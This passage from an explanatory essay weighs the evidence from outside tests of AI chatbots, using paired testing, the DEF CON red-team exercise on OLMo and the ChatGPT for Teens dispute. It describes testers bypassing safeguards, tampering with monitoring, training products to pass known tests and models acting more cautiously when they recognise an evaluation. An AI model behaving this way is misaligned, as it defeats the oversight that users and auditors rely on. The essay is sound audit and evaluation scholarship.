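Those two products are only illustrations, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates on them do not represent average use. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A test that lasts for hours may therefore exaggerate the risk to a distressed user who asks one question, but be quite realistic for one who talks to the chatbot all night.

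Meta has itself relied on staged conversations. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026) recounts a WIRED investigation into contractors who posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. One round, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. Meta defended such testing as a "responsible, industry-standard practice". Meta can consistently hold that these tests compare safeguards but don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use, but in that case the Journal's test was also evidence about Meta's safeguards.

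### When outsiders cannot check the figure

Only Meta could verify the 0.02% figure, and only OpenAI can check its own usage estimates. OpenAI has acknowledged that the most informative evidence about leading models depends on private data like this.

An honest count can still be badly off when the thing counted is rare. Suppose that a million responses contain 200 sexual ones and that the detection software wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and the company will overstate the problem several times over unless it corrects for them. If the software misses half the real cases, the company will understate the problem. The count also depends on which conversations are included. OpenAI's 1.3 million came only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and left out Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files.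 In Meta's case, a count of users under 18 may leave out teenagers who had registered as adults.

The definition of a failure can matter more than any of this. Google's rate of less than one in 7 million was for content that broke its policies, such as harmful or obscene material, so it didn't measure how often Google's overviews were wrong. Google also counted unique queries, so a bad answer to a popular question may have counted only once. Oumi counted factual errors and found them in roughly one answer in ten.

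An unverified figure still deserves some weight, and a company's refusal to open its data does not prove that the true rate is high. But the figure does not negate a documented failure, and it is a poor rebuttal to a claim about the rate if the company will not explain what it counted. Meta has given outsiders reason to ask for that explanation. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that Meta fought New Mexico's demand for its chatbot records, calling it "entirely infeasible" in the time available, and lost. In March 2026 a jury in the same case found that Meta had made false or misleading statements about child safety on its platforms, according to DW.

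## The view that weight depends on method and access

Measurement researchers and auditing scholars judge a finding by the method used to reach it. In their view, a more serious failure calls for more urgent investigation, but its seriousness doesn't make the evidence for it stronger. Some want outside testers to meet a higher standard. Others argue that even an excellent outside test can't settle some claims, because the necessary evidence is inside the company.

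### Paired testing in housing and hiring

Researchers have spent decades refining paired tests for discrimination, and the National Academies' *Experimental Methods for Assessing Discrimination* explains how they work. To test landlords, researchers draw a random sample of advertised apartments. They recruit two testers who differ in race, match them on everything else a landlord might care about, such as income and rental history, and train them to behave alike. Both testers ask about the same apartment, in random order. The researchers repeat this with many pairs and estimate discrimination as the average difference in treatment, such as the difference in the number of apartments shown.

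The random order matters because somebody else may rent the apartment between visits. If the white tester always went first, these ordinary rentals would look like discrimination. The random sample stops researchers from visiting only agents with a bad reputation, but it covers only homes that appear in the advertisements.

The same method works for other purchases. Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 testers to 153 randomly chosen car dealers around Chicago to bargain from a script. They did not tell the testers that the study was about discrimination. Dealers' first offers were about $1,000 above the dealer's cost for white men and about $1,935 above it for Black men.

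### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that no two testers are identical. Researchers can match testers on income and education, but an employer also notices their manner and confidence. Close matching can make the problem worse, because small differences may decide the outcome once the large ones are gone. Heckman and Siegelman also noted that trainers in some prominent studies had told testers how pervasive discrimination was. The testers may then have behaved in ways that helped produce the expected result.

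Researchers responded by sending résumés instead of human testers. In one well-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés and sent them to employers in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. Tester behavior could not explain that gap, though distinctive names may suggest social class as well as race.

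Heckman and Siegelman had a second objection, which applies to paper applicants too. Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, explains it with a simple model of hiring. Employers interview applicants whose overall quality seems likely to clear a bar, but the résumé shows only part of that quality. Suppose that the hidden part has the same average in both groups but varies more in one of them. If *x* is the quality on the résumé, *c* is the bar and *σ* is the spread of the hidden part, then an employer who does not discriminate at all offers an interview with probability

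Φ((*x* − *c*) / *σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take an invented case in which *σ* is 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants. If the résumés fall one unit short of the bar, 25% of white applicants get an interview and 16% of Black applicants do. If the résumés are one unit above the bar, the figures are 75% and 84%. The gap changes direction although the employer applies the same bar to everyone. The same mechanism can hide real discrimination.

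Neumark's remedy, published in 2012, is to send résumés of varying quality. It assumes that employers value a given qualification equally in both groups. If better qualifications then raise one group's chances less, the hidden part of that group's quality must vary more, and researchers can estimate the difference and correct for it. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich applied the correction to ten earlier studies that had the necessary data. The housing results held up. In the labor market, about half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. An estimate that loses significance is uncertain and does not show that employers treat everyone alike. Still, a large body of careful tests, nearly all in agreement, supported a weaker conclusion than almost everyone had drawn from it.

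### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbots make paired testing easier in one respect. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly. A tester can therefore send it the same text twice with only the applicant's name changed. To run the same test on a firm's human recruiters, an auditor would have to gather them all and ask them to assess the same applications, and the recruiters could hide their real preferences.

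For a live product, Cen and Alur go too far when they add that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Its maker may change the model next week or run it differently in the app and through the API. A chatbot may also use the first prompt in a pair when it answers the second, so each prompt needs a fresh account or a chat with memory switched off. One pair shows very little, because answers vary by chance.

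Human testers can also bias long conversations. A researcher who expects a chatbot to encourage an eating disorder may unknowingly press a little harder when posing as a girl than when posing as a boy. To prevent this, the tester can follow a fixed script, which makes the conversation less natural, or the organizers can hide the test's purpose from the tester, as Ayres and Siegelman did.

The objection about spread applies as well, because coders usually mark an answer as harmful once it crosses some line. Suppose a chatbot is equally cautious with girls and boys on average, but its answers to girls vary more. Girls will then get more harmful answers on mild prompts, where most answers are safe, and fewer on severe prompts, where most answers are harmful. Both gaps are real for the users who receive those answers, but neither shows that the chatbot is more or less careful with girls on average.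 A tester can guard against that mistake by using prompts of varying severity, much as Neumark used résumés of varying quality.

The random sample is the hardest part to copy. Housing researchers could sample apartments from newspaper ads, but outsiders have no list of real chatbot conversations to sample from.

### A protocol for outside tests

A newsroom or campaign group could adapt all this into a procedure of eight steps.

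1. State the claim, and write down what result would count against it. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The tester starts from a presumption, for instance that the product treats two groups alike, and has to show that the results would be unlikely if that were true.
2. Fix the prompts and the scoring rule before the counted run begins, and leave a dated copy with someone else. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend this because it stops auditors from fitting the question to the answers. They also value unstructured testing as a way to discover new failures, so it makes sense to explore freely first and then count on fresh prompts.
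3. Record the date, the app or website, any version the product displays, the country, the type of account, its stated age and its settings, including memory.
4. Repeat each prompt in a new chat, since one answer may be a fluke.
5. Keep every transcript in full, including refusals and conversations that led nowhere.
6. Run a comparison, such as an adult account, a rival product or a harmless version of the same request. Alternate the two in random order, so that an unannounced update is likely to affect both.
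7. Have a second person score the answers without knowing which account or product produced them, and publish how often the two scorers agreed.
8. Send the company the findings with enough of the record to check them, and publish its reply. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

Showing that a product can behave a certain way doesn't require the repeats or the comparison, but showing how often it does requires nearly everything on the list. CCDH's API test of ChatGPT met several of these requirements by using scripted, repeated prompts, but neither it nor the test of ten chatbots included harmless requests for comparison.

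### Screenshots and confessions

A screenshot is weak evidence even when it is genuine. It usually leaves out the start of the conversation, where the user may have asked the chatbot to play a villain or give wrong answers. It rarely shows the account's settings, the saved memories or the number of earlier attempts. Anyone can also forge one in minutes. A continuous screen recording from login to final answer is better, and a conversation that the company can look up in its own logs is better still, because the company can check whether it took place.

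When testers ask a chatbot to explain itself, it may reply that its makers designed it to keep lonely users talking. This reply is quotable but poor evidence about the design. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions. A chatbot inclined to agree with its user may also repeat the suspicion implied by the question. The reply does prove that the product will write such a sentence, which could matter if the company has promised that the product won't mislead people about itself.

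### The DEF CON exercise

In August 2024, organizers at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas tried out a demanding standard of proof on 495 testers, as *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes. The testers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran with a safety filter called WildGuard. Over two days, they prepared 200 flaw reports. A panel that included staff from OLMo's own safety program judged the reports against the model's documentation, which had been deliberately written to overstate what the model could do. A successful report had to show that the flaw was important, that the evidence supported it and that it contradicted the documentation.

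The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. Many testers had found a single prompt that got past the safeguards in a familiar way, and the panel wanted proof of a systematic failure. McGregor and colleagues argue that a single harmful answer may reflect how the tester picked the prompt more than it reflects the model.

They give no count of accepted reports, but the panel paid $7,400 of its $10,000 in prize money. It offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure, and gave one participant a $1,000 bonus. If it made no other payments, between 20 and 110 of the 200 reports earned money.

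The winner of the bonus, a security engineer, began by submitting single prompts and was annoyed when the panel rejected them. After several discussions, the engineer learned to demonstrate wider failures and earned $2,350. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The documentation appeared to allow that use, and the panel responded by changing it to rule out legal advice. The change warned careful users but did not stop the model from giving the advice.

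The $50 prizes encouraged testers to mass-produce prompts that defeated the safeguards, so the panel stopped paying for single prompts of that kind after the first day. The software logged every prompt and answer, so testers could not hide their unsuccessful attempts, but spot checks still found reports whose arguments did not match their data. Testers also had no tool for labeling the answers they collected.

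The organizers caused the most awkward problem by connecting WildGuard to OLMo more loosely than the panel expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, but did not block the answer. This setting, which the testers could not see, contributed to many of the reported failures. A company could likewise object that an outside test had measured a faulty configuration, but the objection does not help the company much if the public uses that configuration.

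The panel's standard is better suited to claims about how well a filter works overall than to absolute promises, which one counterexample refutes. The standard also gave the developer's representatives a large say in which flaws were important. Volunteers argued the participants' side at DEF CON, but a tester who reports a flaw to a company usually won't have that help.

### What outsiders cannot establish

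Better testing procedure cannot solve every problem. Casper and colleagues use the term black-box access for cases where a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Such a tester can prove that a failure exists but not that it never occurs, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Testers also choose inputs that seem relevant to them and may miss the ones that matter. They cannot examine the model separately from its filters. A company that learns the test questions can also train its product to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

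An auditor with white-box access can see the model's internal numbers and retrain it. The auditor can then calculate which inputs are likely to break the model instead of guessing, and can train it briefly on a few harmful examples to find out whether a dangerous ability remains beneath the safeguards. Casper and colleagues also give the example of sycophancy. An outsider who wants to show that a chatbot does not flatter users' politics can only collect many examples in which it doesn't. An auditor with white-box access could check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, the model can hardly be tailoring its answers to that difference. The idea is promising, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyze large models thoroughly in this way.

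Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, design documents and the company's own test results. Meta's internal chatbot rules were information of this kind, and they changed how the Journal's conversations looked.

Cen and Alur agree that outsiders cannot establish a developer's intentions, but they warn against relying on internal material alone. The same training data or design can produce many models that behave differently, so an auditor who inspects either one learns little for certain about the finished model and has to query it to see what it does. Cen and Alur therefore treat query access as the minimum for any audit and would add more access where the claim requires it. This seems right. Testers can query the app to find out whether a chatbot gives a 13-year-old dangerous advice, but they would need the company's files to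 find out whether the company knew.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, try to combine the two kinds of evidence. Under their method, assessors interview everyone from managers to the people affected by a system, then grade both how it was built and its results. The researchers tried the method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found early signs that it worked. They do not claim to have shown that a better process leads to better results, so a good grade for process does not offset a bad answer in a transcript.

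### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues ask how much to rely on an audit, given what the auditor could see. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Their cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Typical time and access | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
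| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some view of the model's internals; staff interviews and decision records | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; secret training runs | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that no expert has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

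In January 2026 only the lowest level was achievable, and auditors had completed just a few early examples. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as one of them. METR is a research group that evaluates AI models. At this level, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust.

A journalist with a consumer account has less access than any of these auditors, but at least knows that the product tested was available to the public that day. An AAL-1 auditor lacks that assurance, because auditors confirm only at AAL-2 and above that the model they examined is the one the company has released. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the system it examined and still mislead, because the company has since changed a filter, a hidden instruction or the choice of model.

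Access also limits what outsiders can say about a company as a whole. A company may run internal tools, or special versions for particular customers, that have weaker safeguards than its public chatbot, and good results from testing the chatbot don't show how those other systems behave.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with inside access usually needs the company's invitation, and the company can choose someone friendly, pay for the audit and restrict what becomes public. Brundage and colleagues take this danger seriously, and report that outside evaluators usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts and depend on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Companies can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it, and some do not name the evaluators they used.

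An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle, even if payment doesn't depend on the verdict. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, and to the Boeing 737 MAX, for which regulators let Boeing certify too much of its own work. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, avoid depending heavily on one client and wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions when a company withholds information without good reason.

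Few of these protections exist yet, so uninvited testers still have a role. A newspaper can publish without the company's permission, and its queries look much like any other customer's, so the company has little chance to prepare. But the newspaper sees far less than an invited auditor would. An invited audit that found no problem and a hostile test that found one can both be accurate, so a reader should ask what each tester could see and who could have stopped publication.

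Companies have not always wanted auditors to examine the inside of their systems. According to Casper and colleagues, Google argued while lobbying the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. A company that takes this position can still criticize an outsider's choice of inputs, but it can hardly dismiss a test just because the tester worked from outside.

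### When the audit produces the result

Even complete access does not protect auditors from their own mistakes. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) set out to check whether five widely used safety benchmarks measure what they should. They edited the test questions, making some changes that should not affect a model's score, such as new formatting, and others that should. They then ran 200 questions from each benchmark on two small open models. They had full control of both the models and the testing software, and they still found five kinds of error that nobody could have detected from the final numbers.

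Some of their edits never reached the part of the software that produced the score, so one formatting change had no effect on two benchmarks. A reader would have concluded that the models were stable. In another case, the program that extracted answers from a model's text could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong. On a test of social stereotypes, the software treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. One model's score of 99% therefore looked like near-perfect fairness, when the model had preferred the stereotype almost every time.

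The other two errors concerned interpretation. An early version of the analysis separated each question from its edited version when calculating the margin of error, which made that margin unreliable. The main measure also gave models higher scores for changing their answers, even on one benchmark where a fair model should not change them. Li and colleagues also introduced a scoring bug while fixing another, and noticed it only when they looked at the raw output.

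None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks they recommend, and none could have, because two of the checks were not yet fully in place. Their work is a single case study, and they make no claim about how common such errors are elsewhere.

The same kinds of error could easily occur in a test of a live chatbot. Li and colleagues scored one benchmark with a program that recognizes refusals by ten patterns of wording, and they had not checked how many refusals it missed. A program like that could also count an answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, even if the chatbot then supplies what the user wanted, as several did in the CCDH and CNN test. Human coders can make similar errors if the scoring rule is vague.

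Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a log of every error they found, with its date, cause, fix and effect on the headline figure. A campaign group could do this at little cost. If it discovered that its coders had counted warnings as harmful answers, it could publish the failure rate before and after the correction, so readers would see how much the result depended on that rule.

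## Whether the tested product was the one people use

A careful test can still examine the wrong product. When Common Sense Media tested how chatbots respond to users with mental health problems, Meta answered that the test took place "before we introduced important updates to make AI safer for teens" (Education Week, 2025). Other companies object that the testers used the API instead of the app, or an account in an unusual state. These are factual claims that can be checked, and how much they weaken a finding depends on how much the tested product differs from the one people use.

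### The API and the chat website

Wang and colleagues measured one such difference. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule). Six benchmarks covered general abilities such as arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, and the other three covered social bias, sycophancy and factual knowledge. Between March and May 2026, the researchers ran every question five times through each route, always in a new chat with memory off.

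All seven systems scored lower on the website than through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points. Repeated runs also agreed less often on the website, 94.8% of the time compared with 96.9% through the API.

Some individual gaps between API and website results were large enough to reverse a conclusion. On a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% on the website. On the bias benchmark, it did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but worse on the website. In a few cases, models did better on the website than through the API.

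The largest average gap, about 12 points, was on sycophancy. That benchmark gives the model two versions of a personal dispute with the blame reversed, and measures how often it sides with the writer both times. Campaign groups and journalists test social behavior like this far more often than arithmetic, so the overall average gap of 3.4 points may understate how much the choice of route affects their results.

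Testers may not be able to make the API fully imitate the website. When Wang and colleagues added hidden instructions to the API, it became about as inconsistent as the website, but the accuracy gap between the two remained almost unchanged. Adjusting the randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing how long a model could reason had a significant effect in only one combination of model and benchmark.

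The study does not prove that the website makes the same model worse, since the two routes may have used different model versions. The researchers used short benchmark questions and one subscription tier per company. For ChatGPT, that tier was Enterprise, which businesses buy, so even the website results may not describe what a teenager with a free account sees.

Kirgis and colleagues compared the API with the chat interface in 20-turn conversations. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. But ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat interface. OpenAI had presented both API versions in its documentation as suitable for evaluating the chat product. The study had only 14 conversations per group and its human graders agreed only moderately, so the sizes of these differences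 are rough.

A tester therefore can't correct an API result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A failure found through the API is a good reason to test the app, but it doesn't show that the app fails too. The same limit applies to the benchmark scores companies publish at a model's release, if those scores also come from the API.

### What a user's history changes

Even inside the right app, two people can get different answers because the product uses what it has stored about them. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) examined this before the API study. Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both papers, but Angelina Wang is not the Wang of the API study. For the 2025 paper, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users pasted the same 13 prompts into their own accounts and sent back the answers. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models through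 the API, without any stored information about users.

Answers varied much more in users' real accounts than through the API. Asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but 35% of the time in users' accounts. On one medical question with four possible answers, all four appeared in users' accounts. The researchers chose benchmark questions on which the answers already varied, so most questions would probably show less variation. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of memory from the other differences between the API and the app.

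To examine memory more directly, Wang, Ho and Koyejo placed samples of real users' chat histories before 514 benchmark questions. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini then gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten runs without a history. Some of those new answers would have appeared by chance in ten more runs without a history. Invented user profiles sometimes produced more varied answers than real users' histories, so a simulated user can also exaggerate the effect.

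Most testers open a new account so that others can repeat the test, but most people who rely on a chatbot have used it for months. A tester can cover both situations by running the same prompts on a new account and on one with several weeks of ordinary use. Asking real users to run the prompts gives even better evidence, though it suits questions about companies or restaurants more than questions about self-harm.

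Language models are also a poor substitute for users' judgment. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested how well four language models could predict users' satisfaction with parts of personalized research reports. None did better than always guessing the more common answer.

### Amazon's shopping assistant

Researchers can also test the right product with a request that no customer would make. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, looked at how language models are tested for bias against dialects. In one earlier method, researchers gave a model a tweet and asked it to guess the writer's job or a suitable criminal sentence. The results may reveal a prejudice in the model, but people don't use a shopping assistant for either task.

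Harvey and colleagues also found a fault in the paired tweets behind that method. Paid workers had rewritten tweets from African American English into standard American English. They were told to correct punctuation and expand abbreviations, which also made the rewritten tweets more formal. Many workers removed swear words too, although they had been told to keep most of them. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swearing than the rewritten version. A model that responded worse to the originals may have been reacting partly to the swearing.

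The researchers' own audit judged how well Amazon Rufus, a customer service chatbot, answered people seeking help. It needed no more access than any customer has. The researchers generated new prompts with the same meaning in several dialects. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in dialects whose speakers often face discrimination, and typing errors widened the gap. The prompts used dialect features that linguists have documented, so they only approximate what real customers would type. But Amazon could not object that the audit tested a different system or an irrelevant task.

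### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

The disagreement between OpenAI and Common Sense Media in October 2026 involved almost every form of this objection. Common Sense had published its questions about the teen product in August, on the day OpenAI announced it. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea of a separate experience for minors and asked how long alerts took to reach parents, how often the system failed to send them, and how well OpenAI detected teenagers who gave a false age. Common Sense therefore chose these questions before seeing which tests went badly.

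Its Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half from July 13 to August 17 and the rest from August 25 to September 28. OpenAI introduced the teen features gradually, so the testers confirmed that their accounts had them. They also showed OpenAI a draft and made corrections. On October 7 the Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Fried quotes OpenAI's reply that the testing did not accurately reflect "how ChatGPT's teen safeguards work in practice".

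The product was still changing during the second round. OpenAI released some of the features more than four weeks after announcing them. During one test conversation about psychosis symptoms, ChatGPT asked the tester to choose between two responses, saying this was feedback on "a new version of ChatGPT". Evidently, one account can receive answers from more than one version on the same day.

The Institute discloses its funding from companies whose products it rates. OpenAI is one of Common Sense's funders. Its money is no reason to exaggerate OpenAI's faults, although money from OpenAI's rivals could be. None of OpenAI's published objections were about the funding.

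### The missing parental alerts

The Institute's most alarming finding was that more than a dozen new accounts set off no alerts. The testers played four invented teenagers, two with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures.

OpenAI said most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), an OpenAI representative explained that linking can take several hours because the company checks that it is not connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. OpenAI has committed to sending alerts within an hour once linking is complete.

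This reply seriously weakens the evidence from accounts linked less than about three hours before testing, because those tests don't show that the alerts fail once active. The Institute says it had linked every account before the conversations began. If the app showed accounts as linked while the alerts were still inactive, it misled parents as it had misled the testers. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing the draft.

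For accounts with older links, however, Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writing for the Institute, reports failures "well beyond that window". One such failure is enough to prove that the alerts can miss an explicit disclosure, but estimating how often they do requires knowing how many accounts were tested. A system that caught 78% of such conversations would still miss both conversations in a test of two about 5% of the time. If the alerts had failed on all of ten accounts with active links, a catch rate above about 26% would be hard to defend.

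OpenAI did not switch on eating-disorder alerts until September 10, so any conversations the two eating-disorder personas had before then could not have triggered one, however long the accounts had been linked. At least one free, linked account belonging to a "16-year-old" was in use on September 17, which suggests that some of this testing took place after that date.

The Institute also concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of what a teenager writes. The evidence for this is weaker. Its wider testing produced four alerts, which it says went only to accounts with weeks of such conversations. But those accounts had also had weeks to finish linking, and the alert emails the Institute published came from paid accounts, while the new accounts were free. Because history, link age and subscription all differed, the test can't show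 which of them mattered.

One of the alerts after the launch may also have come from an account without weeks of history. The test took place on August 28, three days after the second round of testing began, so the account could have had weeks of history only if the testers had used it before that round.

Two alerts across 450 prompts does not mean the system had a 0.4% success rate. Psychiatrists judged that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, which is a different question from whether a parent should get an alert. The prompts also came from one account, and a well-designed system might not send a new alert after every message. The timing of the alerts is more informative. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure, while the two after the launch arrived within an hour. By that measure the alerts had improved, although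 four cases are very few.

The Institute and OpenAI could settle most of this by combining their records. The Institute knows when each conversation began, and OpenAI should know when each link became active, whether its software flagged the conversation and whether it sent an alert. To test whether an account's history matters, somebody would have to link a group of accounts, wait at least a day, use half of them for homework and half for sensitive topics over several weeks, and then hold the same explicit conversation on all of them.

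### Seven days of claiming to be 13

The Institute also registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, and its testers then behaved like younger teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT repeated that age, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

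According to Fried, OpenAI responded that age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately uses several signals instead of just accepting the age a user states. It said users get some added protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in the teen product.

The test shows that a child who states an age of 13 can still spend a week in the adult version. It does not support the warning in the Institute's summary that such teenagers "may never" get the teen experience, because the testers stopped at half the time OpenAI says it may need. Both sides may also be right about the interim protections. The testers saw no change in the safeguards, but they could easily have missed a safeguard that applies only to certain requests.

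An outsider could easily resolve part of this by running the same accounts for another two or three weeks. That would still not show how well age prediction works for ordinary teenagers, whose accounts may be older and whose habits are less contrived. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish what share of accounts known to belong to minors it detects by a given day, and what share of adults it wrongly places in the teen version.

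### The fall in hotline mentions

The fall in hotline mentions from 33% to 23% comes from the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. Chance alone can produce a gap between two samples, so the first thing to check is whether 201 prompts are enough. If each response is independent, the number needed in each round is about

*n* = 1.96² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average of the two rates, here 0.28, and *d* is the difference between them, here 0.10. The factor 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% level. The result is about 155, so 201 responses per round are enough, though not by much.

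The table applies the same reasoning to the other measures the Institute reported for these prompts. The last column was calculated from the Institute's rounded percentages.

| What the response contained | Before launch | After launch | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | About 3% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% | About 4% |
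| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% | About 7% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% | About 50% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | About 2% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | Under 1% |

The evidence that ChatGPT got better at telling teenagers to talk to a trusted adult is about as strong as the evidence that it got worse at naming hotlines. The broadest measure, whether it suggested any resource at all, barely changed.

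The responses were not all independent, because many prompts belonged to sequences in which one answer could affect the next. If the 201 responses carried less information than about 155 independent ones, the fall in hotline mentions would no longer be statistically significant at the 95% level. But the Institute used the same prompts both times, which removes some of the chance variation.

The change in hotline mentions varied widely by topic. On depression prompts, mentions fell from 63% of responses to 3%. A rate of 3% is possible only with at least about 30 responses, so there must have been at least 18 or so fewer mentions on depression prompts alone, compared with about 20 fewer across the whole list. Mentions also fell for mood, mania and psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. On substance use they rose from 4% to 58%. The overall fall therefore depends heavily on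 the mix of topics, and a list with more questions about drugs and fewer about depression could have shown a rise.

This makes it easier to believe OpenAI's reply that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing to users under 18. Teenagers may ask about drugs more often than the testers did, or may have brought up more crises of every kind once school began. Some of the extra referrals may have been unnecessary. The Institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts, though none of the prompts warranted one. A rise in total hotline displays would therefore not prove that more teenagers in danger saw a hotline.

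OpenAI's data count against a general decline in hotline mentions, but they don't affect the finding that ChatGPT gave no resource of any kind in 26% of warranted cases after the launch, which doesn't depend on a comparison with July. The margin of error is about six points either way if the responses are independent, so the 74% of cases in which ChatGPT did give a resource is still far below the Institute's target of 95%. The testers did not calculate how often they agreed on scores, so a second team should rescore the transcripts before anyone relies on small differences.

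The teen mode may not have caused the fall, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. OpenAI could check by running the 201 prompts several times on the July and September models, each with the teen settings on and off. It could also publish the share of real crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared, broken down by topic, before and after the launch. A total for all under-18 users would not show what caused the fall or how often a hotline appeared in real crisis conversations.

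### When a model recognizes the test

The product may also behave differently because it is being tested. Developers report in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models, that some models show signs of recognizing an evaluation. A consumer account hides the tester better than a laboratory benchmark does, but the model may still recognize a test from the conversation itself. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' exchanges, the simulated user kept typing messages while supposedly calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital. ChatGPT-5 responded as if this were real, but its response does not show whether the model had internally registered the scene as artificial.

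The main danger is that a model behaves more cautiously when it detects a test, which makes the measured failure rate too low. A documented failure is still just as strong as evidence, since the product failed even under conditions that favored good behavior. Favorable results, such as the Institute's finding that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, become weaker evidence. Comparisons over time also become less reliable, because a new version that is better at spotting tests can look safer than the old one without being any safer for ordinary users.

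The bias can also make a test overstate the failure rate for real teenagers in danger. A model that treats a tester's crisis as fiction may leave out a hotline that it would have given if it had treated the crisis as real. However, some real teenagers also write in ways that sound invented.

Testers can estimate how much a product's behavior changes when it recognizes a test by writing two versions of the same request, one that sounds like a test question and one that copies the way people write and arrives in the middle of an ordinary chat. If the product is much more careful with the first version, testers should distrust clean results from scripted prompts. If it treats both versions similarly, recognition is less likely to have distorted the findings, but testers can't rule that out, because the model may have recognized both as tests.

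## How the reported cases were chosen and counted

Readers of an outside test see only the cases left after a series of choices. The testers choose the topics and prompts, how often to try each prompt, and which answers to print. Other people then choose which findings to repeat. Even honest testers have to make these choices, and each choice can make a failure look more or less common than it is.

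### From 207 false claims to one headline

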